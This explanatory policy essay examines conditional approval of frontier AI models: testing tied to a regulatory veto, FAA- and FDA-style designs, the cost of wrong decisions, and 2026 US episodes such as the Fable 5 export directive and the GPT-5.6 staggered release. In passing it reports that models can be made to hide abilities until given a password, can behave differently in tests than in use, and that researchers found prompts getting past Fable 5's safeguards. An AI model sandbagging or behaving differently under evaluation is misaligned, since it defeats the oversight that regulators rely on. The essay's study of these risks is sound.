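# Conditional approval of AI models: making release depend on explainability, transparency and company safeguards

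## What conditional approval means

Under conditional approval, a developer may not release a new AI model until a regulator finds that the model, or the company behind it, meets certain conditions. Most proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models that roughly match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones of their time. The proposals are usually modeled on the way agencies certify aircraft and approve drugs.

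An episode from June 2026 came close to conditional approval. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was preparing to release its next model, GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration had asked the company to stagger the launch because of security concerns, with the government approving access customer by customer. This was a request, not a legal veto. Under conditional approval, a law would authorize the wait, OpenAI could read the conditions beforehand, and the government would have to reach a decision.

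### Testing joined to a veto

The general name for such regimes is approval regulation. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define it as regulation in which a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before some further activity, such as releasing a product, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may go ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an AI approval process, defines it more narrowly. The experiments must demonstrate that the product is safe, and without explicit approval the firm cannot legally market it or, in some cases, develop it. Both definitions combine mandatory testing with the power to refuse approval, but Carpenter and Ezell's leaves room for a regulator to approve a model with known dangers because its benefits outweigh them.

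Conditional approval needs both testing and a veto, because a developer is free to ignore test results if nobody can block the release. A veto without testing keeps firms out of a market, as a quota or a high fee does, but doesn't show whether their products are dangerous.

The veto also changes how firms behave long before any decision. Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons, drawn from formal models and the history of drug regulation. The regulator can insist on particular test methods because it needs the results to make its decision. Firms also test more because the regulator's bar for release is probably higher than their own. A firm with more products on the way has reason to keep the regulator's good opinion, which can make the next approval more likely and quicker. Most of the cost of such a regime therefore comes from the experiments, not the agency's ruling. It is less clear whether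 AI companies would respond as drug companies do, and Carpenter and Ezell think the drug model would fit frontier AI badly if applied unchanged.

Whoever holds a veto over release can err by approving a dangerous model or by refusing a safe one. Rules without a veto avoid false refusals, but they leave each developer to judge its own model.

### Origins in 2023

The idea drew wide attention in the United States on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted an agency that could issue and revoke licenses, and Altman agreed. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate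 Judiciary Committee* (2023) described his proposal as a US or global agency that would license the most powerful systems.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, proposed a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. According to the law firm Pillsbury, developers would have to make a safety case and prove that a program's benefits outweigh its harms, and the agency would review programs before and after release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, saw no need for a new agency and instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk is greatest. When Graham pressed her on licenses, she acknowledged that some tools might need one.

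*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) developed the proposal in more detail. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that a developer cannot easily prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models spread quickly. All three are reasons to act before release. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and a way to make companies comply. They included licensing as one option for enforcing compliance, with a warning about overregulation.

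In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a legislative framework for licensing AI companies. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. The framework did not become law.

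Some of the early positions have since changed. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Altman was urging Congress to reject pre-release approvals and fund testing at the Commerce Department instead. In late July he told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), but that is much broader than supporting a veto. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, moved toward stricter control. He backed disclosure laws in 2025, then called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) for a government power to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. Both men run companies that such a regime would govern, so their statements are better evidence of what the industry would accept than of what would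 work.

### Rules that resemble approval

Several other kinds of rules give regulators or the public some power over AI models, but none of them alone lets a regulator forbid a release because of test results.

- Notification means telling the government about a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required developers of some powerful models to report certain test results, and Carpenter and Ezell cite it as testing without any link to approval.
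- Registration puts a company or a model on an official list. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would be a registration scheme if Congress struck out the license.
- Disclosure duties require a developer to reveal what it does. California's SB 53, which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass, is a law of this type.
- Under self-certification a company checks its own work and vouches for it. At the 2023 hearing Montgomery proposed that companies assess the impact of their higher-risk systems and attest that they had done so.
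- Voluntary testing depends on the developer's consent. The US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, but confers no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).
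- Liability comes after harm. Graham's example at the hearing was a faulty ladder, whose buyer can sue the maker.

A company can also hold back its own model. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the release of a new model, Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, as Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. The decision involved both a standard and a refusal, but OpenAI had set the standard itself and could have lowered it.

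Approval can exist alongside these other rules, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that it does in many industries. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework combined a license with disclosure duties and a right for injured people to sue.

### Conditions before release and after it

"Conditional" has two senses in this debate. The regulator may grant approval only after the developer meets release conditions, which are requirements for offering a model to users outside the company. Approval may also be provisional, meaning that it lapses, or the regulator can withdraw it, if the developer neglects its later duties.

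Many designs use both. In *Certified Safe*, a developer must meet a list of requirements before release, and approval then brings further safety and security duties. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes other arrangements. A developer might get a single license before starting work on a model and keep it only by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. Or it might need a license only to deploy the model, and the regulator would review how safely and securely the company had trained it.

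The case for continuing duties is that tests before release miss things. Smith thinks it likely that many models will show new capabilities and weaknesses even after a careful evaluation. Anderljung and colleagues add that people find ways to enhance a model once it is in use, so its risk can change even if the developer doesn't change the model. They want developers to repeat the risk assessment when important new information appears.

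Withdrawing approval is fully effective only when the company runs the model on machines it controls, because the company can then switch off access. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Smith gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. A regulator that revoked approval of such a model could stop the developer from distributing it further, but could not recall copies already downloaded. Control over these models therefore depends almost entirely on the conditions set before release.

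Release conditions also do not by themselves govern internal use, in which a developer uses a model it has not released and may never release. Smith warns that a foreign state could steal a model from a poorly secured computing cluster during training, so he and some others would require permission for training as well.

### What the conditions can cover

The conditions fall into three groups. The first is explainability, which is how far people can accurately say why a model produced an output. A regulator might ask a developer to show that the reasons a model states for a recommendation are the ones that led to it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is one source of evidence. Blumenthal and Hawley did not list explainability among their license conditions. Smith wrote in early 2024 that the internal processes of complex neural networks were still not understood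 at a fundamental level.

Transparency means that a developer tells the public, a regulator or an auditor about a model and how the company made and tested it. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have developers disclose essential information about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate a model. Marcus's version included something like a nutrition label. Transparency is different from explainability, because a developer could publish everything it knows about a model whose answers nobody can explain.

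Firm-level safeguards apply to a whole company rather than to one model. They include security, internal controls, audits and board oversight. Smith's examples include limits on which staff can access a model and programs to catch insiders who might leak it. Amodei would require companies to protect their models' weights and to hire or train people to attack their systems to find weaknesses.

Firm-level safeguards raise the further question of whether a regulator should approve each new model or license companies it judges fit to build models. Licensing companies is a form of entity-based regulation, which places duties on a company because of its size or activities rather than on particular models or uses. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug regulation applies to the molecule even more than to the firm. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework leaned toward licensing companies. Smith would allow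 several licenses at once, so that Microsoft might need one for the data center, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to deploy it.

Approving models and licensing companies both have weaknesses. Carpenter and Ezell give several reasons why approval may suit frontier AI poorly, including the difficulty of defining the regulated product. Licensing companies partly avoids that difficulty, but a well-run company can still build a dangerous model, and a regulator may hesitate to revoke a company's license because the penalty is so heavy. A regulator can also combine the two by making a company's security or audits a condition for approving its next model.

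### What makes a developer safer

One argument for release conditions is that they would give safer developers an advantage over their rivals. Here, a developer is safer if its models and conduct carry less expected harm to others than its rivals' do. Expected harm is the probability of each kind of harm multiplied by its severity, summed over all kinds. This standard is relative, so the safest developer in a reckless industry may still be dangerous.

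A developer can also be safer than another in one respect and less safe in another. Suppose two companies face only two risks: theft of the model, which does 100 units of harm, and a serious case of misuse, which does 20. Company A has a 1 percent chance of theft and a 20 percent chance of misuse, so its expected harm is 1 + 4 = 5. Company B guards its model less well but trains it better. It has a 4 percent chance of theft and a 2.5 percent chance of misuse, so its expected harm is 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. B is safer overall, though its model is four times as likely to be stolen. If theft did 150 units of harm instead, the expected harm would be 5.5 for A and 6.5 for B, making A safer overall.

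A regime that set conditions only for security would favor A in both cases. Real regulators would not have such figures, either. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the harms from frontier AI are deeply uncertain, meaning nobody can assign them reliable probabilities, whereas drug regulators mostly know which injuries to look for. The choice of conditions therefore partly determines which developers count as safe. Amodei, for example, would confine the government's veto to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up those dangers. A company that did well on all four would pass even if it was careless with its users' private data.

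## How an approval process would work, step by step

*Certified Safe* (Cole Salvador, 2024) proposes one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. Salvador based the process on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies each new type of aircraft in the United States, and a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run it. Suppose a developer under these rules plans a new language model, which it wants to offer to the public through a website and to other companies through a programming interface.

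### The trigger

The developer first reports how much computation it plans to use in training. If the total exceeds 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the model enters the approval process. The regulator can also include a model slightly below this threshold if its design is unusual. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵. A law could also cover developers based on their size.

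Training compute is a convenient trigger because the developer knows it before the model exists, and the machines and money involved are hard to hide. But it is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time. Salvador cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth as many in two years, and would no longer require approval even though its capabilities were the same. Computing also gets cheaper, so more developers can afford 10²⁶ operations. The regulator then has reason to lower the threshold, to catch dangerous models, and also to raise it, to keep the number of applications manageable.

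A regulator could measure capability instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, or standard tests. But a regulator can't run benchmarks on a model that doesn't exist yet, so it couldn't use them to decide who needs permission to train. This definition also drops older models as the frontier advances, even though they remain as capable as before. A regime with two approvals could use planned compute to decide who needs approval before training, and measured capability to decide who needs it before release.

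### Approval before training

The developer's model is above the threshold, so the developer applies for a training authorization. The application describes the model and its training data, gives a timetable with the compute for each stage, and predicts how capable the model will be at set checkpoints during training. It also lists the safety measures for the training run and shows that the data center is secure enough for a model that capable. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks the predictions, safety measures and security.

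The predictions matter most because they determine how strict the protections must be. A developer that overestimates how capable its model will be pays for security it doesn't need. If the model turns out to be more capable than predicted, the developer may have to stop training. For example, the board can order a pause if the model already matches the best in the world a third of the way through training.

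Like Smith, Salvador wants this early approval because of the risk of theft. He also wants it because a developer could use a model irresponsibly before releasing it. He accepts that a first version of the regime might require approval only before release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing the earlier approval in stages. At first, companies would only notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case for each run, and eventually they might need permission. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) favors having developers make the safety case for release before development starts. At that point the case could rest only on predictions, and the developer would have to make it again once there was a model to test.

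### Tests and the release decision

While the model trains, the agency writes a list of requirements for release, which Salvador calls the certification basis, and the developer plans how to test each one. The requirements can be quite specific. One aircraft rule, for example, requires an emergency way for a flight attendant to get into the cockpit if the pilots are incapacitated. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For a language model, the agency might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a social bias benchmark. If the model looked likely to browse the internet on its own, the agency might also require it to reliably obey websites' rules for automated visitors.

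After training, the developer runs the tests. Its testers must try to draw out the model's worst behavior, using any method that future users will have. If a requirement is too abstract for a single test, the developer makes a safety case that breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The agency repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and adds some of its own. It has full access to the model, including its internal workings.

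If the model doesn't meet a requirement, the agency can ask for more evidence. The developer can also change the model or narrow its planned use. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so the developer might prefer to give up the public website and sell only to selected companies. Once the board is satisfied, it issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may offer the model and how to keep it safe. Deploying the model in any other way is illegal.

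### Duties after release, and withdrawal

The company must then report incidents and near misses, admit inspectors, and keep testing the model as people find new ways to enhance it. If the company retrains the model to fix a flaw, it notifies the agency, which can rerun some of the tests while the model stays in use. The agency can fine the company, or suspend or revoke the model's approval. The FAA used a similar power in January 2024, when it grounded Boeing's 737-9 MAX aircraft until inspectors had checked them.

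Several proposals in Congress in 2026 would create parts of this process. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors licensed by the government. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend the model, according to *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026). But the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. Senate negotiators want to go further and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

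The US government has already blocked access to a model without any such law. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide, after another company found a way around the model's guardrails and alerted officials. The government later lifted the restrictions, but Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, complains that it never explained its decision or said what had made the model safe. Salvador's design would have given both the government and Anthropic a written list of requirements for judging the flaw.

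### Five unsolved difficulties

Salvador considers 12 practical challenges to his design and rates five as "deep," meaning that approval will not work without much more research on them:

- Unapproved deployment. A company could secretly copy a model after training and use it internally, or win approval for one model and deploy another.
- Writing the requirements. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a frontier model could cause harm, and failures that look minor separately may combine into a serious one.
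- Showing that a model meets the requirements. Tests of AI models are unreliable. Researchers have shown, for instance, that a developer could make a model hide its abilities until it receives a password.
- The decay of the compute threshold.
- The time and cost of regulation, which could erode the American lead in AI.

Salvador thinks the difficulty of writing the requirements may be the most serious threat to an approval process. Specific requirements are easier to test but leave gaps, so a model that passes them all may look safer than it is. Broad requirements leave fewer gaps but are harder to test. He suggests starting with broad ones while regulators have little experience.

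### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Salvador took his model from aviation, but politicians more often compare AI approval to drug approval. According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product and the firm behind it, knows the main risks and has tests for them, can see that firms are developing and testing a product, and can enforce its rules. Frontier AI falls short on all of these conditions, but on some more than others.

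Drug regulators can pool results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. AI models change much more easily. Companies fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose) and build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools or work through long tasks. Either can alter the risk, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as new. It is also unclear whether a developer who trains a second model nearly identical to an approved one would need a separate approval.

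The proposals only partly cover how to handle changes to an approved model. ControlAI would have the regulator check modifications, particularly those that enhance a model's capabilities, and automatically approve applications that are substantially similar to existing licenses. Salvador would have the developer repeat a sample of the tests, depending on how significant the change was. Neither proposal includes a way to measure significance. A developer could also make 20 small updates that together produce a very different model. To detect this, the regulator could compare each update with the last version it tested in full instead of with the previous version.

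Identifying the firm is easier now because few companies build frontier models, but Carpenter and Ezell note that falling costs could bring in many smaller developers. The company that offers a model to the public also may not have built it. Such a company may add its own safeguards, or leave them out, without knowing enough about the model to test it properly.

The estimate of risks is the weakest part of the comparison. Drug regulators have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely a drug is to cause it. AI testers rely heavily on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and they tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave well during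 tests and differently in use.

Drug trials are hard to hide because they involve hospitals, professional bodies and an official register. AI developers can test a model without telling anyone, and may not record the results. Large training runs are easier to detect because they use so many chips and so much electricity. Approval would also be harder to enforce for AI than for drugs. Doctors and insurers steer patients toward approved drugs, but AI has few comparable institutions, and models from countries with looser rules can reach users anywhere.

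Carpenter and Ezell see weak enforcement and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk as the greatest obstacles, but not as permanent ones. American drug law began in 1906 by letting the government remove products from the market, and Congress added review before sale only in the 1930s, as testing methods improved. AI regulation could develop the same way, starting with reporting duties, but a catastrophe could come before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

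### The arithmetic of wrong decisions

Even a fairly good test makes many mistakes when most models are safe. Suppose 1,000 models come up for approval and 5 percent of them are dangerous. A test that catches 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of the safe ones would miss 10 dangerous models and fail 95 safe ones.

| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 40 | 10 | 50 |
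| Safe models | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All models | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The process cuts the share of dangerous models among those released from 5 percent to about 1.2 percent. But 95 of the 135 refusals, or 70 percent, are false. Salvador asks for tests with high sensitivity and specificity. He counts meeting a requirement as the positive result, so in his terms this test has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. Counting danger as the positive result would swap the two figures.

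Whether the process is worth having depends on what each outcome costs. Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *d* the share of those that the tests catch, and *f* the share of safe models that they wrongly fail. Let *H* be the average net harm a dangerous model would do if released, *V* the value lost when the regulator refuses a safe one, and *C* the average cost of delay and testing per application. The harm avoided exceeds the costs when

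*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V* + *C*

With the figures above, this becomes 0.04*H* > 0.095*V* + *C*, or *H* > 2.375*V* + 25*C*. If a safe model is worth 100 units and delay and testing cost 6, then *H* must exceed 387.5, so the average dangerous model must do about four times as much harm as a safe one does good. If only 1 percent of models are dangerous, the harm must be about 20 times as great, because every application is still delayed and tested but the process stops far fewer dangerous models. It is therefore worth setting the trigger so that harmless models never enter the process.

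Longer lists of requirements can also lead the agency to reject more safe models. Suppose the agency sets 20 requirements and the test for each wrongly fails 1 percent of safe models. If the errors are independent, about 18 percent of safe models will fail at least one test.

The formula leaves out an important benefit, which is that the process can prevent harm without refusing any model. Developers who expect a test may build safer models or never submit the most dangerous ones. The formula also assumes that a refusal prevents all the harm the model would have done. If a rival's model would have done half of that harm anyway, *H* must be twice as large to justify the process. Nobody has reliable figures for *p* or *H*, and the choice of *C* is just as contentious.

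### The objection from delay

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, like a drug. The White House soon softened this, but critics had already taken up the comparison to drugs.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* opens with beta blockers, a common treatment for high blood pressure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites expert estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year, and it blames the FDA's incentives. People notice when an approved drug kills patients, but rarely when patients die waiting for one. The essay calls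 these deaths an "invisible graveyard." In the example above, an AI regulator would be blamed for the 10 dangerous models it approved and hear little about the 95 safe ones it refused, so it would tend to make its tests too strict.

Delay could do even more harm with AI than with drugs. A drug treats particular diseases, but people can use a general-purpose model to read medical scans, discover drugs or find weaknesses in software, so holding it back could slow progress across the economy. According to the essay, drugs also typically take 10 to 15 years to develop, while many AI models last only 10 to 15 months.

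In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (May 2026), Castro cites the FAA's safety reviews for new aircraft, which take five to nine years, as an example of how long approval can take. He argues that American rules would burden American companies without keeping the technology from determined criminals, because other countries will keep producing powerful models, some of which anyone can download. He also warns that a government with a veto could punish companies it disliked, and gives the example of Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, during which officials could have held up all of the company's commercial releases. He compares AI models to speech and publishing, where American law generally imposes penalties afterward instead of requiring permission first.

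These arguments are strongest in cybersecurity. If the regulator refuses a model that is good at finding software flaws, law-abiding defenders can't use it to repair their systems, while attackers may find a foreign model that does the same. Castro would instead spend more on repairing insecure software and on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests models with their developers' consent.

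### Short deadlines, reversible decisions and provisional approval

Some of the figures for delay overstate how much time a regulator's review would add. The 10 to 15 years for a drug cover everything from discovery to registration, including years of laboratory work and trials. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, even though the agency approved many more drugs. This decline helps the case for approval only a little. Eleven months is most of the life of many AI models, so an AI regulator would have to be much faster than the FDA.

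The agency might be able to review models quickly, since most tests of a model take far less time than a clinical trial. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which is about reviewing research plans, also suggests that automation could make review much faster than the FDA's. Congress could also set a deadline, as it did in 1938, when it gave the FDA 60 days to deny a new drug, and in 1962, when it extended this to 180 days. A law for AI would have to say what happens if the agency misses the deadline. Automatic approval would let dangerous models through whenever the agency was short of staff, while automatic refusal would remove the pressure on the agency to decide quickly. Staffing is a concern, as Sexton says CAISI has a budget of $15 million and needs at least $100 million a year.

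A fixed review period also does less harm than it first appears to, because people can keep using the previous models while they wait. If every model waits two months, users are always two months behind, and they lose the improvement in models over those two months. This loss grows as progress speeds up, so a delay that seemed to matter little when the law passed could later matter a lot.

The main argument for accepting some delay is that refusals, unlike catastrophes, can be reversed. Sexton proposes that decisions to block or release a model be temporary and reversible wherever possible, which would reduce the harm from false refusals. Suppose every refused model in the earlier example gets a second test, whose errors are independent of the first test's. About 86 of the 95 safe models would pass, but so would 8 of the 40 dangerous ones. False refusals would fall from 95 to about 10, and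 false approvals would rise from 10 to 18. The result would be better if developers fixed the dangerous models between attempts, and worse if they only learned how to pass the test.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, because patients may die waiting for a treatment. The argument for delaying release to avoid irreversible harm is therefore strongest when that harm would be much larger than any plausible harm from waiting, as with a pandemic from an engineered virus. There is little reason to hold a model back over fraud or biased answers, which a company can often correct after release.

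Provisional approval gives the regulator an option between full release and none. Sexton would let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a model first and widen access later. This partly answers the cybersecurity objection, and even *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* accepts early access for defenders. Early access also gives the regulator evidence from real use. The regulator needs this evidence because safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns.

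Drug companies, however, have a poor record of completing the further studies they promise. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments. An AI regulator could avoid this by making approval expire unless the developer delivered the promised results. Like withdrawal, expiry would work only for models that the developer still controlled.

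Castro's worry about politics also applies to the current arrangements. The Fable 5 suspension showed that the government can already block a model, and published conditions would at least give the company grounds to challenge the decision. Sexton concedes that a formal power over releases could still tempt a president to interfere. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* responds to the speech objection by arguing that an approval process would give developers enough procedural protection even if the First Amendment covers language models.

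His point about foreign models is harder to answer. If a comparable model appears abroad three months after a refusal, the refusal has delayed the risk by three months. Defenders can use that time to repair software, but it helps much less against a threat such as a new biological weapon, because a defense may take years to develop.

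## Which existing release controls count as conditional approval

Among the United States, China and the European Union, only China requires a regulator's decision before a general-purpose AI service can open to the public. EU law will require outside approval for a small class of high-risk systems, and it lets the European Commission act against a general-purpose model after release. The United States has no law requiring approval, but in June 2026 its government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold one back. Critics say the government now effectively licenses AI models.

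No American measure so far has combined a legal veto over release with conditions that the developer can read beforehand.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has crossed the benchmark's threshold and become a "covered frontier model." Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early.

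The government can have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to the other trusted partners. The public release may come well after that, so a participating developer could wait considerably longer than a month to reach ordinary customers.

A high benchmark score brings a model within the framework, but the order sets no result that would permit or prevent a release, so it contains no release condition. Explainability and public disclosure play no part in it either. The security and confidentiality requirements it mentions apply to the government's access to the model, not to how the company is run.

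Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 of the order authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as a source of licensing power, but the clause doesn't stop them from using another law. A White House official later cited it as a bar on mandatory licensing, which is broader than its wording supports. Section 5 preserves the powers that Congress has already given to federal agencies, and the government used one of them ten days after the order.

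### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of organizations doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the government on June 12 ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

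The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the directive took a model off the market for something that people could already do with its competitors. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the government has not published evidence against it.

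The government did not publish the order either. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely legal basis is an export control law from 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export license for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

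The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations on June 26 and lifting the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

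For 18 days, a government department kept a model off the market by legal order, had it tested, and decided when it could return. This is the closest the United States has come to conditional approval, but it was done without clear conditions. Anthropic didn't know before June 12 what standard its safeguards had to meet, and Axios found it unclear even on June 30 which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. The new classifier may have been enough. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research. It is unclear whether the government demanded these promises about the company's conduct in return for lifting the controls.

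Export law is also poorly suited to judging whether a model is safe, because it governs who receives a technology. A company that could verify nationality might have kept Fable 5 available to every American, including any who wanted to misuse it.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The request to OpenAI came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called this a short-term step and objected to making it the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from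 people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the company had the go-ahead (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026), and the model went on general release two days later. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, but he did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The changes may have concerned the model, its safeguards or only the release plan.

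The government tested a model, the company made changes, and a wider release followed. This sequence resembles an approval process, but nobody published a standard for the model to meet.

### The claim that this is licensing in fact

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the case most fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. After what happened to Anthropic, any request to another company carried an implicit threat.

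The White House denies that companies need its permission to release a model. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted", that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release, and that any testing or meetings were voluntary. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

The denial is legally correct about GPT-5.6, but it doesn't fit the events of June as a whole. If Just Security is right about the legal basis, the letter to Anthropic literally imposed a license requirement. Both Anthropic and the commerce secretary also wrote of the government's approval. The think tank's claim that the administration acted without explicit statutory authority is also weak, because the export control law is a statute, even if Congress passed it with other technologies in mind.

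It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was, because the threat of an export order can work even if the order is not very likely. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, while Anthropic lost about 18 days of access to a model that customers were already using. If a day of withdrawal hurts a company three times as much as a day of delay, 18 days of withdrawal would hurt as much as 54 days of delay. A company would then do better to accept a 13-day wait whenever it put the chance of an export order above 24 percent (13 ÷ 54). The factor of three is a guess, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate.

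"Licensing" still seems too strong a word for what the government did. A licensing system has an application, a standard and a decision, and it treats comparable companies alike. The public evidence covers two companies over about four weeks, and doesn't show whether Google or Meta would have needed clearance. The government had an informal veto, which it could back with a legal power when it chose. The difference between this and licensing may be small for a developer about to launch a model. It matters more beforehand, when the developer can't find out what to prepare for, and afterward, when it has no stated reasons to challenge.

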